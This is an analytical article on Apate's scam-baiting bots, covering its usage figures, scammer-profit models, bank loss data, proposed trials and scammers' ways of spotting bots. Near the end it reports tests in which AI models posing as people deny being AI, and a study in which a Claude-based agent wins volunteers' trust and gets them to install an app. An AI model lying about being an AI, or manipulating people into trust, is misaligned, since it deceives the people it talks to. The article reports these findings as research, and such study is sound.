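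The bank's count is a few months older than Apate's total, so the bank's share has probably grown. Apate told Australia's Economic Accelerator that its technology was in use in Britain and South-East Asia and it was introducing bots for WhatsApp and Telegram. A fifteenfold increase is possible for a young company adding customers and new kinds of conversation. Part of the increase could also come from a change in how Apate measures time, since a text chat has no obvious length.

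### How long is a text chat?

One of Commonwealth Bank's bots exchanged 258 messages over 48 hours with a scammer who was posing as Elon Musk and selling Tesla shares. He first wanted bitcoin, but the bot persisted until he gave it the details of an Australian bank account. The bot occupied him for only part of the 48 hours, because the messages were 11 minutes apart on average and he presumably slept. If he wrote half of them, the conversation took him about an hour at 30 seconds per message, or more than four hours at two minutes per message.

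Apate hasn't explained its method, but it almost certainly doesn't count the whole time from the first message to the last. Commonwealth Bank's bots had 2,249 conversations open at once on one Thursday afternoon, and they started very roughly 1,000 a day. If that afternoon was typical, the average conversation stayed open for about two days. Even at one day each, the bank's 272,000 conversations would come to 745 years, over 40 times the 17 years Apate reports for all its customers.

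That leaves two likely methods. Apate may leave text chats out of the 17 years, and 紫牛新闻 does at one point describe the total as time on calls. In that case, dividing by 2.5 million conversations gives too low an average call length, because some of those conversations added no time. If half of them were text chats, the calls would have averaged over seven minutes, about six times the latest average for TPG. That seems rather long, so perhaps it is more likely that Apate adds an estimated time for each message. The 17 years would then depend heavily on that estimate, since doubling it would double the time credited to every text chat.

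A scammer can also write to several people at once. If he divides an hour equally between five chats and one is with a bot, the bot takes up 12 minutes of his time, but software that treats the whole hour as one active session would record 60 minutes. Counting the time he needs to read and write each message avoids this problem. The problem hardly arises on the telephone, since a person can usually hold only one conversation at a time.

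The problem with calls is that a scammer may not be on the line. Fraudsters often dial large numbers of people automatically and assign staff only to the few who seem likely to fall for the scam, according to ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025). A bot that listens to a recording telling it to press 1 wastes only the dialling system's time, which costs almost nothing. Kaafar says recordings and scam bots are a minority of callers, but they could still affect the total because the average call is so short. If a quarter of the pilot's calls had been 30-second recordings, they would have accounted for 35,000 of its 155,000 minutes, or 23%.

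Instant hang-ups inflate the total time much less. In the invented set of 1,000 calls, the 800 shortest account for only 12% of the total time. Apate's figure of 17 years could therefore be roughly right even if most of its 2.5 million conversations ended almost immediately.

The total could also be too low, because a scammer who believes he has found a victim may spend time after the call checking for the payment, or ask a colleague to help with the next call. Apate's bots can't measure that time, which is probably short for calls that end within a minute.

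### Other figures that don't fit

Several other published numbers for Apate are much too large to be consistent with the October totals. One is that its bots handle "hundreds of thousands of calls a day". At 200,000 a day, they would have reached 2.5 million conversations in less than two weeks. Joffe speaks of tens of thousands of scammers a day across all channels, and the announcement of the Mobileum partnership, as printed by Pipeline, also gives "tens of thousands of interactions per day". At 20,000 a day, 2.5 million conversations would take about four months. That is plausible as a recent rate, although the average over two years is about 3,400 a day.

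The larger number might describe the calls that telephone companies' filters block. TPG's Vodafone brand blocked 37 million calls in 2025 up to mid-December, or about 105,000 a day, so a few networks together could easily block hundreds of thousands a day. The claim is therefore probably either a reporting error that confuses blocked calls with answered ones or a figure for how many calls the system could handle.

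"Millions of hours" a month is even further from the other figures. One million hours is 114 years, nearly seven times the total Apate says it has reached since it began. Someone may have written hours instead of minutes, since the 9,000 hours a month that Apate has averaged since June 2025 is about half a million minutes. The figure could be correct in hours only if it counts text chats for as long as they stay open. Counted that way, Commonwealth Bank's 2,249 simultaneous conversations would add up to 1.6 million hours a month if it always had that many. Nobody would be writing anything during most of those hours, so they can't be added to or compared with the 17 years.

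The claim that TPG diverted 600,000 calls in six weeks is almost certainly wrong. That would be more than 14,000 calls a day, while Niesche's figures work out to fewer than 2,000. It is also more than the nearly 590,000 calls that Lacsina gives for the whole period since April 2025. Most likely, somebody rounded the running total up to 600,000 and paired it with the wrong period.

Kaafar's "almost 10,000 scam calls a day" has a similar problem. He gave it alongside the 600 hours a month, and together they would mean an average of seven seconds a call. This is further evidence that 10,000 was the system's capacity, or included calls that never reached a bot.

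The different bot counts are easier to reconcile. Apate had 197,000 personas in August 2026 and more than 350,000 bots in October, and it may have generated another 150,000 in between. It could also count a persona twice if that persona has both a voice bot and a text bot. Reports of only "thousands" of bots, such as Сизов's, may refer to the bots in use, while the 350,000 may include every persona on file.

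Most of the 350,000 bots can't have done much. The 2.5 million conversations average about seven per bot. If the 17 years are all talking time, spread over two years, on average only eight or nine bots were talking to a scammer at any moment.

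## Whether wasted time means fewer victims

A scammer who is talking to a bot can't talk to anyone else. That protects people only if he would otherwise have reached someone who paid, and if he can't easily make up the lost time. None of Apate's totals measures either condition. The case that bots reduce losses therefore depends on economic models, an estimate of the losses prevented at TPG, and the fall in losses among Commonwealth Bank's customers.

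### Herley's model of a scammer's profit

In the 2012 paper on Nigerian scam emails, Herley treated each person a scammer pursues as an investment that may not pay off. A failed attempt costs the scammer C, and a successful one earns him a net gain of G. If a share d of the population would pay, he can make a profit by pursuing everyone only if

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of targets would pay, each victim has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt for the scam to be profitable. Spam escapes this limit because a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Most scams don't, because at some point a person has to answer the victim's questions or find mule accounts to receive the money.

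In the model, a scammer who doesn't have the resources to pursue everyone scores each person on whatever he can see and pursues only those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more victims but wastes more effort on people who never pay. The failures that take up a lot of his effort are people who believe him for a while and then back out.

In one of Herley's examples, a scammer gains nine times as much from a victim as a failed attempt costs him. If 10% of people would pay, then at the most profitable cut-off he pursues 81.8% of them and 18.2% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, he pursues 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number he robs 24-fold, from 81,800 per million people to 3,400, because he has to be much choosier.

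Herley suggested giving scammers plausible targets who would never pay. He noted that scambaiters already did this, but by hand and for fun. In his model, when potential victims are very rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number robbed a thousandfold.

That result doesn't apply directly to Apate. Making potential victims ten times rarer in the whole population would take nine bots for every real person. But bots don't have to be spread evenly through the population, because they can imitate the people a scammer most wants to find.

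In the 1% example, with a population of a million, the scammer robs 3,400 people and fails with about 12,870, so his profit is 17,730 times the cost of a failed attempt. Adding 10,000 bots that look like promising victims would cut that profit by 56%, if he goes on choosing targets in the same way and each bot costs him as much as any other failure. The bots would add only 1% to the population but make up 38% of the targets he pursues.

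Bots could also ruin scammers who start with little money. Herley imagines one who has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. This scammer has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. If a fifth of the attempts went to bots, the chance would rise to about 67%.

All of this is theoretical, and Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The implausible ones might come mostly from beginners who copy a familiar format and earn very little from it. Herley's model gives good reason to expect that bots hurt scammers, but we can't use it to estimate how much without real costs and success rates.

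### How much income a bot takes away

A simpler model needs only the scammer's time. Let b be the share of his conversations that are with bots, Tv the average number of minutes he spends on a person, and Tb the average he spends on a bot. Only the time he spends on people earns him anything, so his hourly income falls to this fraction of its former level:

(1 − b)Tv ÷ ((1 − b)Tv + bTb)

The table shows how much income the scammer loses if he spends an average of three minutes on each person, including those who hang up. The three minutes and the shares of bots are illustrative. The three bot times are TPG's average for all diverted calls, Apate's overall average and the length of Kaafar's picnic call.

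| Share of conversations with bots | Bot lasts 1.2 minutes | Bot lasts 3.6 minutes | Bot lasts 44 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 5% | 2% | 6% | 44% |
| 20% | 9% | 23% | 79% |

If bots could routinely keep scammers talking for 44 minutes, a few bots would seriously reduce scammers' income. At the average call lengths Apate has reached, income falls roughly in proportion to the share of bots, so a serious reduction would take many of them.

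The time a scammer normally spends on a person matters just as much. If he spends ten minutes on each person instead of three, and a fifth of his conversations are with bots that each hold him for 3.6 minutes, he loses only 8% of his income. In a pig-butchering scam, where one victim can take weeks, a bot that the scammer detects in the first few minutes wastes almost none of his time.

Nobody has published what share of a real scam operation's targets are bots. But in this model, the share of income scammers lose equals the share of their talking time spent on bots, so talking time gives a rough estimate of the loss. Apate's bots have recently taken up about 9,000 hours of scammers' time a month. If the world's estimated 500,000 scammers each talk for 1,000 hours a year, together they talk for nearly 42 million hours a month, and the bots take up about 0.02% of that.

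The effect on scammers who target Australia could be much larger. If they made up 1% of all scammers and the bots talked to nobody else, these scammers would lose about 2% of their talking time. That is still too little to put many of them out of business, but it could spare some people they would have called.

Whether wasting scammers' time reduces the number of victims depends on how the operation responds. If its callers' hours are fixed, a 2% loss of talking time means about 2% fewer victims. But a profitable operation can hire more callers to make up the loss. Suppose a caller brings in $100 an hour and costs $10. Even if bots cut that income by 23%, he still brings in $77, and his employer can restore the original total by hiring 30% more callers. A caller who brought in only $12 would now bring in $9.24, which is less than he costs. Bots should therefore drive out the least profitable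 operations first, while the gangs that steal the most have the most money to replace lost time.

Scammers could also call another country. When Commonwealth Bank (2024) announced an earlier fall in losses, Roberts said he wanted to "make Australia less attractive for scammers". That is a reasonable aim for an Australian bank, but if the same scammers call New Zealand or Canada instead, the number of victims worldwide may hardly change.

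### Why replacing the time isn't free

The obvious objection is that scammers can easily make up a few lost minutes by dialling automatically and adding cheap or forced labour.

A scammer may lose more to each minute with a bot if he uses an automatic dialler. When he dials by hand, he spends much of the day listening to phones ring, so some of the time a bot takes would have gone to waiting anyway. A good automatic dialler has the next person ready as soon as he is free, so he could have spent nearly every one of those minutes talking to a person.

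A stronger objection is that labour is cheap. A persuasive caller who speaks good English is harder to replace than a telephone line, but finding one may cost little compared with what a successful scam brings in.

Bots should, however, be compared with blocking. When a phone company blocks a call, the scammer's dialler loses a moment before trying the next number. Diverting the call to a bot wastes at least as much time, and sometimes occupies a human scammer for several minutes. So even if bots harm scammers only slightly, they probably do more harm than blocking alone. A phone company only has to decide whether that extra harm and the information the bots collect are worth what it pays Apate.

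### The $13 million estimate

TPG's later total was 600,000 calls and more than 500 days of scammers' time, with an estimated $13 million in losses prevented. Five hundred days is 12,000 hours, so the estimate works out to about $1,080 in prevented losses per hour of scammers' time. The pilot's $7.6 million gives a very different rate.

| TPG count | Calls | Hours | Losses prevented | Per hour | Per call |
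|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 280,000 | 2,600 | $7.6 million | $2,900 | $27 |
| Later count | 600,000 | 12,000 | $13 million | $1,080 | $22 |

The time wasted rose more than fourfold between the two counts, but the estimated savings less than doubled. If each hour had kept the value it had in the pilot, the later estimate would have been about $35 million. The estimate follows the number of calls much more closely, so the method probably gives each diverted call the same value, regardless of its length.

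Lost time alone would justify $1,080 an hour only if each scammer took that much from Australians in an average hour of talking. A scammer who talked for 1,000 hours a year would then take more than a million dollars. An experienced scammer who speaks only to people about to pay might manage that, but it seems far too high for someone making first calls to strangers, most of whom hang up. The scammer would also have to be unable to make up the lost hour, because otherwise wasting it would only delay victims' losses.

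The value of $22 per call is also hard to defend. Australian telephone companies block about 1.5 million scam calls a day. If each of those calls would have cost the public $22, blocking them would prevent about $12 billion in losses a year, more than five times what Australians reported losing in 2025. The calls diverted to bots may be more dangerous than the rest, but they would have to be much more dangerous to explain the difference.

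Unreported losses could explain some of it. According to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, the US Federal Trade Commission puts the country's true losses in 2024 at close to $200 billion, about 16 times what Americans reported to the commission that year. If Australians report an equally small share of their losses, $22 a call is less unreasonable than it looks.

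But TPG would otherwise have blocked these calls. If the $13 million is what customers would have lost by answering them, blocking would have saved the same money. The bots' benefit is therefore limited to any additional losses they prevented by occupying scammers or by obtaining information that a bank or telephone company then used.

Account details could in principle explain the whole sum. If each payment was about $4,000, roughly the average loss per scam report in 2024, banks would have had to stop 3,250 payments, or one for every 185 diverted calls.

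### Commonwealth Bank's 76% fall

Commonwealth Bank (2025) compares customers' scam losses in January to June 2025 with those in July to December 2022, when losses peaked. The bank's pilot with Apate started in August 2024, after most of the time between those two periods had passed.

The bank's announcements show most of the fall. Commonwealth Bank (2023) reported that losses in the first half of 2023 were 37% lower than in the previous six months. Losses then halved in the year to June 2024. For the half-year to December 2024, the bank reported a fall of more than 70% over two years, although this covered fraud as well as scams. Finextra's *CommBank strengthens online security as customer scam losses drop*, a copy of a bank press release, gives the same 70% for scams alone.

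| Period | Losses per half-year (peak = 100) | Apate's role |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | 100 | None |
| January to June 2023 | 63 | None |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | About 41, on average | None |
| July to December 2024 | About 30 | Pilot from August |
| January to June 2025 | 24 | Pilot, then full partnership from June |

By the year to June 2024, losses had already dropped to 41, a fall of 59 of the eventual 76 points. More than three-quarters of the fall therefore came before the bank began working with Apate. The true share is probably higher, because 41 is an average for the whole year and losses were probably lower by the end.

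The remaining fall, from about 41 to 24, is still a large one. It means that losses fell by roughly another 40% after the year to June 2024, so Apate could have made a useful contribution. It wasn't the only thing that changed, however. The bank introduced or expanded many other measures between 2022 and 2025:

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| NameCheck | Warns a customer making a first payment if the name and account details don't seem to match |
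| CallerCheck | Lets a customer confirm in the bank's app that a caller really is from the bank |
| CustomerCheck | Lets customers prove their identity in a branch through the app |
| Cryptocurrency controls | Delay, refuse or limit some payments to exchanges |
| Scam Indicator | Uses information from the telephone company Telstra to detect phone scams |
| Intelligence loop | Shares scam numbers and web addresses with other banks, telephone companies and technology firms |
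| Login approval | Asks app users to approve each attempt to log in to online banking |
| Suspicious transaction alerts | Ask customers through the app about payments that look unusual |

On a slide for investors, Commonwealth Bank (2025) lists its work with Apate as one of nine anti-scam measures. Some of the others probably had a much larger effect than a pilot could. NameCheck stopped scam payments worth an estimated A$40 million in the year to June 2024. The following year, while the pilot was running, the bank increased its suspicious transaction alerts tenfold, to as many as 35,000 a day.

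In October 2025 the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, gave the bots more prominence. Commonwealth Bank's *Opening remarks* (2025) mention thousands of bots on voice calls and WhatsApp, then NameCheck and customer education, and credit "these efforts" with the 76% fall. But according to Reverseau, the bots that later held 272,000 conversations launched in August 2025. If that date is right, they can't have contributed to the fall, which the bank measured only up to June.

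### What happened at other banks

ANZ, one of Australia's four largest banks, isn't among Apate's publicly named customers, so its results give some idea of what might have happened without Apate. ANZ (2025) reported that its customers' losses fell by 49% in the nine months to June 2024, compared with the same months a year earlier. Commonwealth Bank's losses halved at about the same time, before its pilot, so the two banks were improving at a similar rate.

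The two banks' losses then diverged. ANZ's fell by only 15% in the nine months to June 2025, while the reconstructed figures for Commonwealth Bank imply a drop of about a third in the year to June. This gap is the most favourable evidence for Apate in the banks' figures. But Commonwealth Bank also increased its alerts tenfold that year, and a comparison of two banks can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of Apate.

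More recent figures have the same problem. ANZ (2026) reported a 24% fall for the nine months to June 2026. Losses at Bankwest, which Commonwealth Bank owns, fell by 43% in the year to June 2026. If Bankwest uses the account details that Apate supplies to its parent, they may have helped. But Commonwealth Bank was also spending more on protection. Its *2026 Annual Review* (2026) puts the year's spending on protection against fraud, scams, cyber threats and financial crime at more than A$1 billion.

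One bank's losses can also fall because scammers move elsewhere. If a bank refuses a payment, the scammer may persuade the victim to send it from an account at another bank. The first bank then records a success, although the victim still loses the money.

### Losses across Australia

National figures don't have that problem because they include customers of every bank. Australians reported more than A$2.18 billion in scam losses in 2025, according to National Anti-Scam Centre figures cited by Bankwest. That was about 30% below the A$3.1 billion estimated for 2022, but higher than the 2024 total of just over A$2 billion.

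Most of the fall in losses came before TPG started diverting calls in April 2025, and losses rose that year. But this isn't good evidence that the bots failed. Even if they did prevent $13 million in losses, that would be only 0.6% of the 2025 total, too little to notice among the other changes from year to year. Reported losses can also rise because more victims come forward.

Australia did better than the United States, where reported losses rose by 25% in 2025 to a record $15.9 billion. But Australian banks and telephone companies have introduced many protections that could explain the difference. Scam operations can also recover quickly from much worse disruption than a bot causes. Fortune reports that after the authorities in Myanmar destroyed much of one notorious compound, many of its operations moved.

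### A fair test

TPG could find out much more by choosing at random whether to divert each suspect call to a bot or block it. Neither group of calls would reach customers, so the test wouldn't expose anyone to extra danger. It would also measure how much bots add to blocking, which is the effect that matters to a company that already blocks scam calls.

Choosing separately for each call whether to divert it to a bot or block it would show whether a scammer who reaches a bot makes fewer calls over the next few minutes. But it would be a poor way to measure losses, because the time a scammer lost to bots on some calls would protect everyone on his list, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

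TPG should therefore group suspect numbers into campaigns, using their calling patterns and any known scripts. For three months, it could divert calls from a random half of the campaigns to bots and block calls from the rest. It would then compare how many calls from each group still reached customers, how long those calls lasted and how much money people reported losing to them. One call centre might run campaigns in both groups, which would make the bots look less effective than they are. Grouping campaigns that seem to belong to the same gang would reduce this problem.

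The test would also need enough bots. TPG now diverts about one in a hundred of the calls it stops, and scammers can still call people on every other network. A small trial might show no effect even if a much larger one would hurt scammers badly. Ideally, several telephone companies would take part and divert nearly all the calls from the chosen campaigns.

Even then, a small effect would be very hard to detect. If bots reduced the number of victims by 20%, the test would need roughly 350 victims in the blocked group to have a good chance of detecting the change. For a 1% reduction, it would need more than 150,000. The whole country reported about 494,000 scam incidents in 2024, so a 1% effect would probably never show up in reported losses. The time scammers spend talking to real customers would be a more practical measure, because every conversation contributes to it, including the great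 majority in which nobody pays.

The account details that the bots collect need a separate test. Withholding some of them from banks at random would give a clear answer, but it would let customers pay into accounts that Apate had already identified. A bank could instead act on every detail and record whether its other systems had already flagged the account. If they hadn't, it could count the payments it stopped between Apate's warning and the day those systems flagged the account or a victim reported it.

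Apate and its customers benefit from a favourable result, so someone else should run the analysis. The National Anti-Scam Centre could choose the campaigns at random, decide in advance which results to measure, and publish them whatever they are.

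## How scammers detect bots and use AI themselves

Scammers have good reason to look for bots, because bots never pay and scammers may lose a mule account to them. The calculations so far assume instead that a scammer treats a bot like any other target. Scammers can also use bots of their own to talk to targets.

### How a scammer can check

Technical-support scammers already screen callers, many of whom found the number in a fake warning on a web page. Scambaiters told Alsyefi and colleagues that some call centres ignore calls from Google Voice and TextNow, two internet phone services. Scammers who do answer may ask for a code displayed in the warning, or for a ZIP code that fits the caller's phone number. The table adds checks that work in text conversations. Nobody has measured the drawbacks in the last column, but they follow from the checks.

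| Check | How it exposes a bot | Cost if the person is real |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the service behind the phone number | Scambaiters often use internet numbers | Loses victims who use the same services |
| Ask for the code in the fake warning | The bot may never have seen the page | Loses victims who have closed the page |
| Ask for a ZIP code | It may not fit the phone number | Loses people who moved and kept their number |
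| Inspect the computer | It may be a virtual machine | Takes a few minutes, and a nervous victim may hang up |
| Ask for a selfie or video call | The bot may have no convincing picture | Puts off shy victims, and the scammer may have to show a face too |
| Search for repeated wording | Bots may send many scammers the same phrases | None, but the gang has to keep and compare its messages |

Bots' repeated wording could help scammers detect them. In the email deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied, an average of 42% of the four-word phrases in a bot's message were new to the collection, compared with 54% in a scammer's.

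A scammer can also ask whether they are talking to an AI. The Wired article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) describes a test in which researchers told AI models to pose as people. When asked a simple question, Claude Opus 5 never admitted to being an AI, and ChatGPT 5.5 did so in fewer than half of conversations. Both admitted it when the researchers said that using AI to deceive people was unethical and demanded a confession, but Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. A scammer could paste that demand into every chat, although a defender can use software to catch a confession before it is sent.

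Some defenders use people to catch such mistakes. In *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that arrive by message, researchers monitored every conversation and stepped in when the language model's replies looked artificial. This supervision makes the bot harder to detect but requires much of the labour it was supposed to save.

Checking whether a target is a bot is worthwhile for a scammer only if it saves him more on bots than it loses him on real people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person is worth $50 to him on average, a bot wastes $5 of his time, and a check catches 80% of bots but drives away 5% of people. The check saves him $4 per bot and loses him $2.50 per person, so it is worthwhile only if more than 38% of his targets are bots. Now suppose a bot also has a one-in-five chance of exposing a mule account that costs $200 to replace. An undetected bot then costs him $45 on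 average, and the check becomes worthwhile once bots make up about 6% of his targets. Apate's move from wasting time to collecting account details therefore gives scammers a much stronger reason to screen.

### What wears out when a scammer recognises a bot

A scammer who recognises a bot can block its number or account and warn his colleagues. This matters most for a social media persona, which is harder to replace because it needs a face, a history and often its own phone number. A honeypot number that one gang has given up on may still get calls from another. One scambaiter told Alsyefi and colleagues that call centres keep even bad numbers on the lists they sell, because a longer list is worth more.

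With call diversion, the bot has no number of its own for scammers to avoid, because the scammer dialled a real customer. If he recognises the bot, he learns that the phone company has flagged his number, and he can switch to another. Scambaiters say that scammers' numbers often last less than a day. The bot's voice and manner are harder to replace than a phone number. Scammers watch scambaiting videos to learn what to listen for, so any recording that Apate publishes could help them.

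### A model of a suspicious scammer

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when scammers screen for bots and both sides can automate. In the baseline version, 30% of the scammer's targets are bots, so he starts each conversation 70% confident that he has found a victim.

Each turn of the conversation then gives him a signal. Green looks like a victim, yellow is ambiguous and red looks like a bot. The colours stand for whatever cues he picks up, such as a target who seems too keen to get an account number. He revises his confidence using Bayes' rule:

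new confidence = *Vp* ÷ (*Vp* + *B*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is his confidence before the signal, *V* is the chance that a victim would produce it, and *B* is the chance that a bot would. A victim produces a red signal 5% of the time and a bot 30% of the time. One red signal lowers his confidence from 70% to 28%, which is 0.05 × 0.70 ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30), or 0.035 ÷ 0.125.

| Signal | Chance from a victim | Chance from a bot | Confidence after the signal | Chance of moving to the next stage |
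|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | 89% | 92% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | 54% | 67% |
| Red | 5% | 30% | 28% | 35% |

A red signal is quite strong, although Satyam and colleagues call single signals "only weakly informative". Even if the next signal after a red one is green, the scammer's confidence recovers only to 58%.

The last column applies to the first two steps of the scam. The scammer builds trust, tells a story about a problem, asks for payment, and finally discloses where to send it. The more confident he is, the more likely he is to move on. He can abandon the conversation at any point, and it may end if he becomes suspicious at the disclosure stage.

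The bot's replies matter most after the scammer has asked for payment. A cooperative reply multiplies the chance of reaching the disclosure stage by 1.5, up to a maximum of 100%, while stalling halves it. The excuses that waste the most time can therefore keep the bot from getting an account number. If the scammer goes ahead at the disclosure stage, a bot that asks for details has an 85% chance of getting them, compared with 30% for one that doesn't ask. But asking also raises the chance of a red signal from 30% to about 52%.

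The scammer scores 100 if a victim pays, and loses 5 for each turn with a bot and 20 for abandoning a conversation. The defender scores 150 for getting account details and 3 for each turn. Software searched for an approximate Nash equilibrium between the two sides' strategies, then simulated 2,000 conversations at each setting. In the baseline version, bots got account details in 22.9% of their conversations, and the scammer got money from 53.4% of victims.

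### How many bots would make scamming unprofitable?

In the model, the scammer starts losing money when bots make up somewhere between 55% and 60% of his targets. At baseline he gains an average of 52.9 points from a victim and loses 32.3 on a bot, so if he never changed his behaviour, he would break even at roughly 62% bots. The full model's figure is lower, probably because he abandons more conversations as bots spread, including some with real victims.

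Bots collect less from each conversation as they become more common. The last column below is the share of bots multiplied by their success rate, except for the totals for 10% and 45%, which Satyam and colleagues report directly.

| Bots among targets | Bot conversations that produce account details | Disclosures per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.4% | 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 22.9% | 69 |
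| 45% | 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 |

When bots make up 80% of the scammer's contacts, he abandons 78% of his conversations and reveals far fewer account details. A bank that wants to collect as many account details as possible should therefore stop adding bots well before scamming becomes unprofitable.

Real bots are far from either point. Even if Apate's bots talk only to scammers who target Australia, they take up about 2% of those scammers' talking time. In the model, a scammer barely screens at that level, since he abandons fewer than 1% of conversations even when 5% of his targets are bots. At today's scale, the model supports using bots to collect account details much more strongly than using them to bankrupt scammers.

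### What happens as both sides improve

Satyam and colleagues give the scammer a detection setting from 0 to 1. At 0, the signals have the odds in the earlier table, and at 1, every bot shows red and every victim shows green. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.25 cuts the success rate of an aggressive bot, which pushes for account details, from 22.9% of conversations to 9.7%. The rate for a conservative bot, which never pushes, drops only from 9.9% to 9.4%. Pushing helps when the scammer can't read the signs, but it soon becomes the clearest sign of a bot as detection improves.

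The defender has a matching setting for mimicry, which moves a bot's signals closer to a victim's. When mimicry is 1, the bot's signals are identical to a victim's. The table shows some combinations.

| Detection | Mimicry | Bot conversations that produce account details | Scammer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% | 14.8 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 51.8% | 20.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 11.7% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4% | 13.3 |
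| 0.1 | 0.25 | 23.3% | 13.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 30.0% | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 36.7% | 18.4 |

Mimicry is ahead of detection in all of the last three rows, although the paper describes them as both sides improving at an "equal pace" and concludes that the arms race favours the defender. Only the final step raises both by the same amount, 0.25, and it does increase disclosures. Even that isn't clearly a fair comparison, because a 0.25 gain in detection may be much easier or harder to achieve than the same gain in mimicry.

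The defender's advantage also comes partly from how the model defines the two settings. Perfect mimicry makes a bot indistinguishable from a victim, so no detector can catch it. Even with perfect detection (a setting of 1), though, raising mimicry from 0 to 0.5 increases the success rate from 2.4% to 8.7%. A real scammer might find a cue that the defender hasn't thought to imitate, such as the delay before each reply, and then better mimicry of everything else wouldn't help much.

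The scammer's score barely changes, and it goes up when bots become better mimics. Satyam and colleagues attribute this to extra revenue from longer conversations, but their scammer earns nothing per turn and loses points for every turn with a bot. A likelier explanation is that he stops trying to tell bots from victims, so he abandons fewer conversations. In any case, the defender wins the arms race only in the sense of collecting more accounts. (The score of 14.8 is also about half the 28.0 that the paper gives elsewhere for what appear to be the same settings.)

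### Running out of accounts

The model also simulates whole campaigns, in which the scammer starts with 50 mule accounts and the defender with 1,000 email identities. The scammer can't reuse an account after disclosing it, and the defender can't reuse the identity of a bot that the scammer recognises when a conversation breaks down. In all 16 campaigns, the scammer ran out of accounts before the defender ran out of identities.

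The model's assumptions make it almost certain that the scammer will run out of accounts before the defender runs out of identities. If about a quarter of bot conversations reveal an account, the scammer's 50 accounts are gone after about 200 conversations, when the defender has lost at most about 200 of 1,000 identities. The model also doesn't let the scammer buy new accounts, although real gangs recruit thousands of account holders a month.

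Reaching more people helps the scammer most. When Satyam and colleagues spread the same number of bots over eight times as many targets, he got through 3,934 conversations before running out of accounts, up from 1,077, and his average score nearly doubled. When he contacted targets eight times faster but the share of bots stayed the same, he only ran out of accounts sooner.

The researchers adjusted two of the penalties, 5 points per turn and 20 for abandoning, to get reasonably close to the results of the email deployment. They also took the probability that a scammer replies from that study, which three of them had worked on. The signal odds, rewards, pool sizes and most of the rules for moving between stages are assumptions. The exact thresholds of 45% and 55% to 60% therefore aren't forecasts, as Satyam and colleagues say. It seems safer to conclude that more bots reduce a scammer's profit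 and that better detection reduces what each bot collects.

The scammer loses no points for disclosing an account, even though the account then disappears from his pool. Since the software chose his strategy using those points, he has no reason to protect his accounts, and he screens only to save time. A real scammer would probably be more careful, so this omission could affect even the direction of some results.

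### How much scammers already use AI

Apate estimates that 20% to 30% of scam text conversations involve AI on the scammer's side. It is unclear how Apate recognises AI, or whether the estimate includes human scammers who use chatbots to correct their English.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking. From late 2024 they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, and used the model to translate their own messages or rewrite them in the style of, for example, a wealthy professional. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

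Some gangs were also testing software that let one worker chat with several victims at once. But nobody described a scam run entirely by AI, because trafficked labour was still cheaper. Apate's figure of 20% to 30% looks low beside these interviews if it counts any help from AI, and high if it counts only fully automated conversations, although the technology has improved a lot since then.

Even during a conversation, it can be hard to tell whether a human or an AI is replying. *The Imitation Game* (2025) describes researchers contacting a criminal service on Telegram. A labelled bot answered first, but the later replies were personal enough that either a human or a language model could have written them.

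The figure based on victims' reports is much smaller. Сизов cites FBI data showing more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses the FBI recorded that year. Victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI, so the true share is probably higher.

### An AI and a human compete for trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could take over the long, friendly part of a romance scam. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two strangers on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis.

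The agent needed a lot of help to pass as human. Software split the agent's messages into short bursts, added small typing errors and delayed its replies. It also summarised each day's chat so the agent would remember it, and restarted the conversation after a long silence if the volunteer seemed willing to talk.

On the seventh day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the humans with 18%, which works out to ten people and four people. Volunteers also gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the humans.

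The difference in installations is only six people, so it could easily be smaller in a larger group. Unless all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The trust scores are stronger evidence, with a *p*-value of 0.007. The apps also differed, as the humans offered a puzzle game and the AI offered a productivity tool.

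According to the paper, the humans in the study were people from the first author's university who had received six hours of training, although Greenberg calls the human partner an expert. They had less practice than a scam compound worker and no quota to meet. The study therefore shows that an AI can build trust over a week at least as well as a briefly trained person, which is enough to make it useful to a gang. It does not show that an AI can outperform a professional scammer.

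According to Greenberg, only one volunteer worked out unaided that one of the strangers was an AI. Once the researchers told the volunteers this, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues suggest that hindsight explains the difference. A scammer who already suspects that a supposed victim is a bot may also find it much easier to spot than these volunteers did. Unlike the volunteers, however, the scammer doesn't have a human partner to compare it with and may not have a week of messages to look back on.

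### When both sides are machines

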